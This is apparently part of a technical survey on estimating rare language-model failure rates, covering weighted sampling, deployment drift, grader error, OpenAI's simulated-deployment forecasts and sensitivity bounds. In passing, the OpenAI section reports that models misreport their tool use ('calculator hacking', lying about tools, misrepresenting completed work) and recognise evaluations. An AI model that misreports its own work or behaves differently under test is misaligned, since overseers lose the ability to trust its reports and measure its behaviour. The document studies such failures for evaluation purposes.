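Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested weighted estimates on events as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could estimate independently. Those independent estimates are a much better reference than a handful of directly observed failures. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2, each weighted estimate used 128 outputs, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the reference. Such an estimate can distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but is far too rough for a release threshold that depends on a factor of two.

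### Weighted ensemble sampling

Another method uses only the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many outputs at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished outputs by how likely a failure appears to be, copy outputs in groups where failure appears more likely, and drop some from crowded groups. Each group keeps its total weight. For example, if a group's only output has a weight of 0.01 and is replaced by ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs that fail. It is unbiased however the outputs are grouped, although poor grouping increases its variance.

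The reported gains are modest. For a toxic continuation of a children's story, which has a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best grouping was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping only by a toxicity score was less efficient than direct sampling. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation over 40 runs was about 1.6 times the probability itself, so a single run gives an unreliable estimate. The reference probability came from about a million direct outputs. That implies only about 13 failures, so the reference is itself uncertain by nearly a factor of two in either direction. The comparison therefore can't show whether the average estimate was off by 1% or 40%.

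The method's clearer advantage is that its samples remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. Evaluators revise grading rules often enough for this to matter. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, two methods that sample from a distribution aimed at the original definition underestimated the new failure rate by about 60%. They had rarely produced the texts that counted as failures only under the lower threshold. The weighted ensemble was off by 1% to 14%.

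### Rates for fixed prompts and rates over deployment

Most of the output-side papers estimate the failure probability f(x) for fixed prompts, not its average over deployment. The table lists the rate each paper estimates and how the paper checks its results.

| Paper | Rate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Dobi and colleagues | All views on one day | Spread of estimates in a simulation |
| Kim and colleagues | Random versions of a template | Interval coverage, only for settings that passed |
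| Angell and colleagues | Fixed prompts | Point estimates against direct sampling |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Fixed prompts | Estimates and single intervals against direct counts |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed prompts | Repeated estimates against direct sampling |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed prompts | Size of errors against independent references |

The failure rate for one prompt can differ greatly from the rate for a close paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to evade refusals. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated failure probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. They also used a random 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest failure probabilities among the other 70%, with good agreement. Because both parts came from the same list of harmful requests, this doesn't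 test predictions for ordinary traffic.

To estimate a deployment rate, the evaluator can draw m prompts from deployment and estimate f(x) for each from k outputs. The variance is then

Var(μ̂) = (1/m) · [Var_q(f(x)) + E_q(v(x))/k],

where v(x) is the variance contributed by one sampled output. Output-side sampling reduces only the second term. Suppose one deployment prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail 10% of the time and the others never do, so the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 random prompts and one ordinary output each, the standard error is as large as the rate itself. Knowing f(x) exactly for all of these prompts would reduce it to 32% of the rate but no further, because the sample contains only about ten prompts on which the model can fail.

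A risk score on the input side can reduce the first term. If it makes those prompts 20 times as common in the sample, there are about 200 of them, and with f(x) known exactly the standard error falls to 7% of the rate. An evaluator who combines the two designs multiplies the weights:

w(x, y) = [q(x)/p(x)] · [P_original(y | x) / P_altered(y | x)].

If the evaluator recorded the first ratio and computed the second, the combined weight is exact. As with ordinary repeated outputs, the evaluator should average the results for each prompt before computing the variance.

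## What the interval leaves out when deployment differs

A correct variance, even with exactly known weights, accounts only for chance in which prompts and outputs the evaluator happened to collect. Five other errors shift the estimate itself:

- The model fails more or less often in use than in the test on inputs with the same recorded features.
- The weights omit a feature that affects failure and differs between the two samples.
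- Usage changes after the evaluator takes the deployment sample.
- The test environment differs from production, for example in its tools or system prompt.
- The grader mislabels outputs.

The first section defined μ relative to a particular grader. Readers usually want the rate of real failures, so in this section a failure is an output that a careful human reviewer would call one. Let q(x) be the mix of inputs when the evaluator took the deployment sample and q_new(x) the mix after release. Let f(x) be the failure probability in the test, f_use(x) the failure probability in use, and g(x) the probability that the grader flags a test output. With perfectly fitted weights and unlimited data, the estimate settles at Σ q g, and its error is

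Σ q g − Σ q_new f_use = Σ q (g − f) + Σ q (f − f_use) + Σ (q − q_new) f_use.

The first sum on the right is grader error and the third is drift. The second is the difference in failure probability for the same recorded input, whether it comes from omitted features, an unrealistic environment or any other cause. None of the three depends on n or m, so more data doesn't reduce them.

### Changed failure probabilities and drift

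Suppose the deployed model in the two-cell example has a search tool that the test lacked, and its failure rate on ordinary prompts is 0.3% instead of 0.2%. The true deployment rate is then 0.494%, while the estimate still averages 0.396%. Drift can cause the same error. If the failure rates match those in the test but the share of risky prompts rises from 2% to 3% after release, the true rate is again 0.494%.

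With 10,000 evaluation prompts and 1,000 deployment prompts, the standard error was 0.076 percentage points, so a bias of 0.098 points reduces the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 75%. If the evaluator collects ten times as many prompts of both kinds, the standard error falls to 0.024 points and coverage to about 2%, because the interval narrows around a biased estimate. Omitted features have the same effect, as in the jailbreak example.

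A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured how recognizable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. The model labeled 5.4% of real production conversations as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests. Much of this recognition came from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. These percentages don't measure how much recognition changes failure rates, but if it does, reweighting the same test can't correct the error.

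The study also found substantial drift. For a typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI changed system prompts during those weeks, so not all of this variation came from users. The study suggests sampling only the most recent traffic, which reduces drift but may leave fewer deployment prompts.

A deployment sample can also be unrepresentative on the day it is taken. OpenAI's sample excluded temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data for model improvement. Weights fitted to such a sample reproduce its mix rather than the mix in all of deployment.

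### Grader error

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of deployment prompts. An AI grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good outputs. The share of outputs that it flags is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1% × 99.99% ≈ 0.009% + 0.100% = 0.109%.

The estimated failure rate is therefore 11 times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve is a real failure. The next table shows the effect of collecting more data. To isolate grader error, it assumes a random sample of deployment prompts with equal weights and uses the exact binomial interval.

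| Prompts | Expected flags | Real failures among them | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 109 | 9 | 0% |

With 100 prompts and no flags, the interval runs from 0% to 3.6%, which is so wide that the error is hard to notice, but with 10,000 prompts the interval nearly always excludes the true rate.

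Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the bias depends on the true failure rate. A grader with sensitivity s (the share of failures it catches) and false-positive rate a overstates failure rates below a/(a + 1 − s) and understates those above. For this grader the boundary is about 1%, so false positives bias the estimate more than missed failures do at most rates a safety evaluator would accept. In the two-cell example, the same grader would raise the estimate from 0.396% to 0.456%.

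The standard correction, due to Rogan and Gladen (1978), starts from the apparent rate p = sθ + a(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ:

θ̂ = (p̂ − a) / (s − a).

An evaluator estimates s and a from outputs that people have also labeled. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, intervals from the raw grades had almost no coverage at most true rates, while corrected intervals stayed close to 95%. The corrected variance is approximately

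[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/k₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/k₁] / (s − a)²,

where k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of good outputs and failures that people labeled.

The second term makes the correction nearly useless for very rare failures. With 10,000 human-labeled good outputs, this term alone gives a standard error of 0.035 percentage points, 3.5 times the failure rate of 0.01%. Reducing the error to a quarter of the failure rate would take about two million labels. The correction can also give a negative rate, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces with zero. In that paper, this happens whenever the apparent rate is below the classifier's false-positive rate of 3.2%. In the example above, nearly half of all evaluations with 10,000 prompts would give a corrected estimate of zero or less, even if the evaluator knew a and s exactly.

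Checking the flags by hand takes much less work, because a person would have to read only about 11 of the 10,000 outputs. Rejecting the false positives would bring the average estimate down to 0.009%. The estimate would still leave out the failures that the grader missed, which can be the larger problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge for production transaction agents had a recall of only about 0.2, meaning it caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a failure rate from zero flags. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

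The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the human-labeled data and the test data. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased if only the share of failures differs between them, whereas the correction used in prediction-powered inference becomes biased. But error rates may also depend on the prompt. Suppose the grader catches every failure in the two-cell example but wrongly flags 0.02% of good answers to ordinary prompts and 0.4% of good answers to risky ones. The weighted apparent rate is 0.423%, slightly above the true 0.396%. If people label a random part of the evaluation set, the unweighted false-positive rate is 0.20%, because risky prompts are so common there. Subtracting it gives 0.22%, which is much less accurate than the uncorrected estimate. To avoid this, the evaluator has to estimate error rates for each cell or weight the labeled data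 too.

A judge's error rates may also depend on which model's answers it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well judges separated right from wrong answers to biology questions, using s − a, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Because the correction divides by s − a, it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and applying one model's rates to another reversed a comparison in Fiedler's case study. An evaluator who calibrates a grader on the previous model's outputs risks the same error.

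### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI's June 2026 study measures how large some of these errors are in practice. The errors it measures would remain even if the weights reproduced a recent deployment mix exactly. The study replays prompts without weighting them, so it doesn't test weighted intervals.

For the replays in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers drew a uniform random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and had the new model write only the next response. GPT-5 graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the same graders measured the rates in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, the researchers updated the procedure after the model's release, then fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Any errors the graders made equally often in both settings largely cancel in the comparison, so the differences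 between forecast and outcome are weak evidence of how far either rate is from the truth.

The forecasts were informative, with an average error of a factor of 1.75 across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 did about as well overall. Simulation was better mainly for behaviors whose rates changed substantially.

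The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the later rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast used roughly 200,000 conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, so it must be based on about three observed cases. The exact 95% binomial interval for three cases in 200,000 runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The later rate is eight times the upper limit and would have produced about 70 cases in a sample of that size.

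The same calculation works for the other behaviors. The table gives six of the 20, with all rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | Forecast | 95% binomial interval | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.4 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 6.5 to 16 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 112 to 144 | 322 |
| Graphic violence | 11.5 | 7 to 17 | 13.7 |
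| Lying about tools | 198 | 179 to 218 | 207 |

Of the 20 intervals, 11 contain the later rate, two of them only just. If sampling error in the forecasts were the only source of error, about 19 should contain it. The later rates also have some sampling error, but it probably explains few of the misses. The interval for fabricated facts is narrow because the forecast rests on about 250 cases, yet the later rate is more than twice its upper limit.

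To find the cause of these errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own production conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and prompts are the same in both cases, so any difference between this replay and real production must come from the environment. Comparing GPT-5.4's replays on its own prompts with its replays on GPT-5.2's prompts isolates the change in prompt mix. The two factors multiply to give the full error, and they can partly cancel.

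The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The largest error from prompt mix alone was a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast. Even perfect weights would have left most of that error. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production, and they report that they have since fixed this.

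Tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on files, websites and services that change. In a separate test on internal coding sessions, the researchers used a language model to simulate the tools. A second model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, chose the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access. Sessions that look real can still have the wrong failure rates, but comparing a deployed model with its own replay can test this directly.

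The study also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, as a substitute for private traffic. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Weighting WildChat to match recent usage might reverse some of this increase, but the study didn't test this.

The increase varied by category. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) separates out six categories connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those of the other categories. The same post gives an average error of only 3.6 for all misalignment categories, so the figure of 37 probably depends on a few extreme ratios. Larger errors for the agentic categories are plausible, since two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user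 messages and few resembled long tasks with tools.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested graders without access to the model's reasoning, which outside evaluators usually don't have either. The average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

OpenAI still uses this kind of estimate, and its GPT-5.5 system card includes rates of disallowed content on production-like traffic. According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The study proposes that future versions oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling. That correction would use the weights discussed in this report, and their variance would add to the errors described here.

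### Sensitivity bounds

The data usually can't show how large these errors are before release. A sensitivity analysis instead assumes a maximum size and reports every failure rate consistent with it. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, do this for weighted estimates using a model by Tan (2006). Each fitted weight ŵᵢ gets an unknown correction factor zᵢ:

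μ(z) = Σ zᵢŵᵢYᵢ / Σ zᵢŵᵢ, with 1/Λ ≤ zᵢ ≤ Λ.

If Λ = 1, this is the ordinary estimate. If Λ = 2, each true weight can be up to twice or as little as half the fitted one, and the factor can depend on whether the prompt fails. This covers omitted features without requiring the evaluator to name them. The estimate is highest when every failure gets the factor Λ and every success gets 1/Λ, and lowest when these are reversed. For a failure rate, the two ends are

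- lower: μ̂ / [μ̂ + Λ²(1 − μ̂)]
- upper: Λ²μ̂ / [Λ²μ̂ + 1 − μ̂]

In the two-cell example with Λ = 2, the estimate of 0.396% becomes a range from 0.10% to 1.57%, before accounting for sampling error.

Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, prove that such ranges are almost always wider than the assumption requires. The true weights must also reproduce the known mix of recorded features. At the upper end of the range above, risky prompts would make up 2.6% of deployment, but the evaluator already knows that they make up 2%. If both cells keep their correct shares, the factors must average 1 within each cell. A cell's failure rate can then at most double or halve, so the range is

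μ̂/Λ to Λμ̂,

or 0.20% to 0.79%. (The upper end is lower than Λμ̂ if any cell's failure rate exceeds 1/(Λ + 1), which is a third for Λ = 2.) This version also bounds the failure probabilities directly. It includes any case in which f_use(x) is between half and twice f(x) in each cell, whether the cause is an omitted feature or a different environment.

The narrower range is correct only if the assumed deployment mix is correct. An evaluator who expects the mix to drift can vary the shares as well. If risky prompts might make up 1% to 4% of future traffic, the two-cell estimate ranges from 0.30% to 0.59% with unchanged failure rates. If those failure rates might also halve or double, the estimate ranges from 0.15% to 1.18%.

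Zhao and colleagues use the bootstrap to add sampling error to the range. The evaluator refits the weights and computes both ends of the range for each resample, then reports the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends. With the narrower range, the evaluator can instead divide the lower confidence limit by Λ and multiply the upper one by Λ, which widens the sandwich interval from 0.25%–0.55% to 0.12%–1.1%.

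These intervals have the same small-sample problems as ordinary ones. In simulations with 200 data points, Zhao and colleagues found that nominal 90% sensitivity intervals had about the intended coverage when the weights were moderate, but too little when some weights were very large. The ranges also can't correct for kinds of prompt with no graded examples, because there are no weights to multiply. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) adds a second parameter, δ, to allow for poor overlap as well as omitted features. Grader error needs its own range of values for s and a.

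### Choosing Λ

These bounds rest on a judgment about Λ. No test of the evaluation data can establish that Λ is 2 and not 5, and an evaluator can make the range as reassuring or alarming as they like by choosing a different value. The ordinary interval has the same serious limitation, because it assumes Λ = 1, which is also a judgment and usually the least plausible one.

Reporting how large Λ must be to change the decision can make the choice less arbitrary. Suppose a developer will release the model in the two-cell example only if its failure rate is below 1%. The upper confidence limit of 0.55% reaches 1% at a Λ of about 1.8, so readers can judge whether an error of that size is likely. Zhao and colleagues recount a well-known precedent from epidemiology, in which Cornfield and colleagues (1959) answered the suggestion that a genetic predisposition explained the link between smoking and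 lung cancer. The predisposition would have had to be nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, which few people found believable.

Past forecasts are a better guide to choosing Λ than intuition. Five of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from the later rate by more than a factor of 1.8, and all five were too low. Sampling error contributed to some of these errors, especially for extremism, and OpenAI's categories and environment may not resemble another evaluator's. Still, the errors suggest that a Λ of 1.8 isn't cautious. Covering the worst error would take a Λ of about 21, which would widen the two-cell range to 0.02% to 6% even without sampling error. A developer that wants a useful range has to reduce the errors, for example by replaying the current model on its own traffic and fixing the environment until the replayed and observed rates agree.
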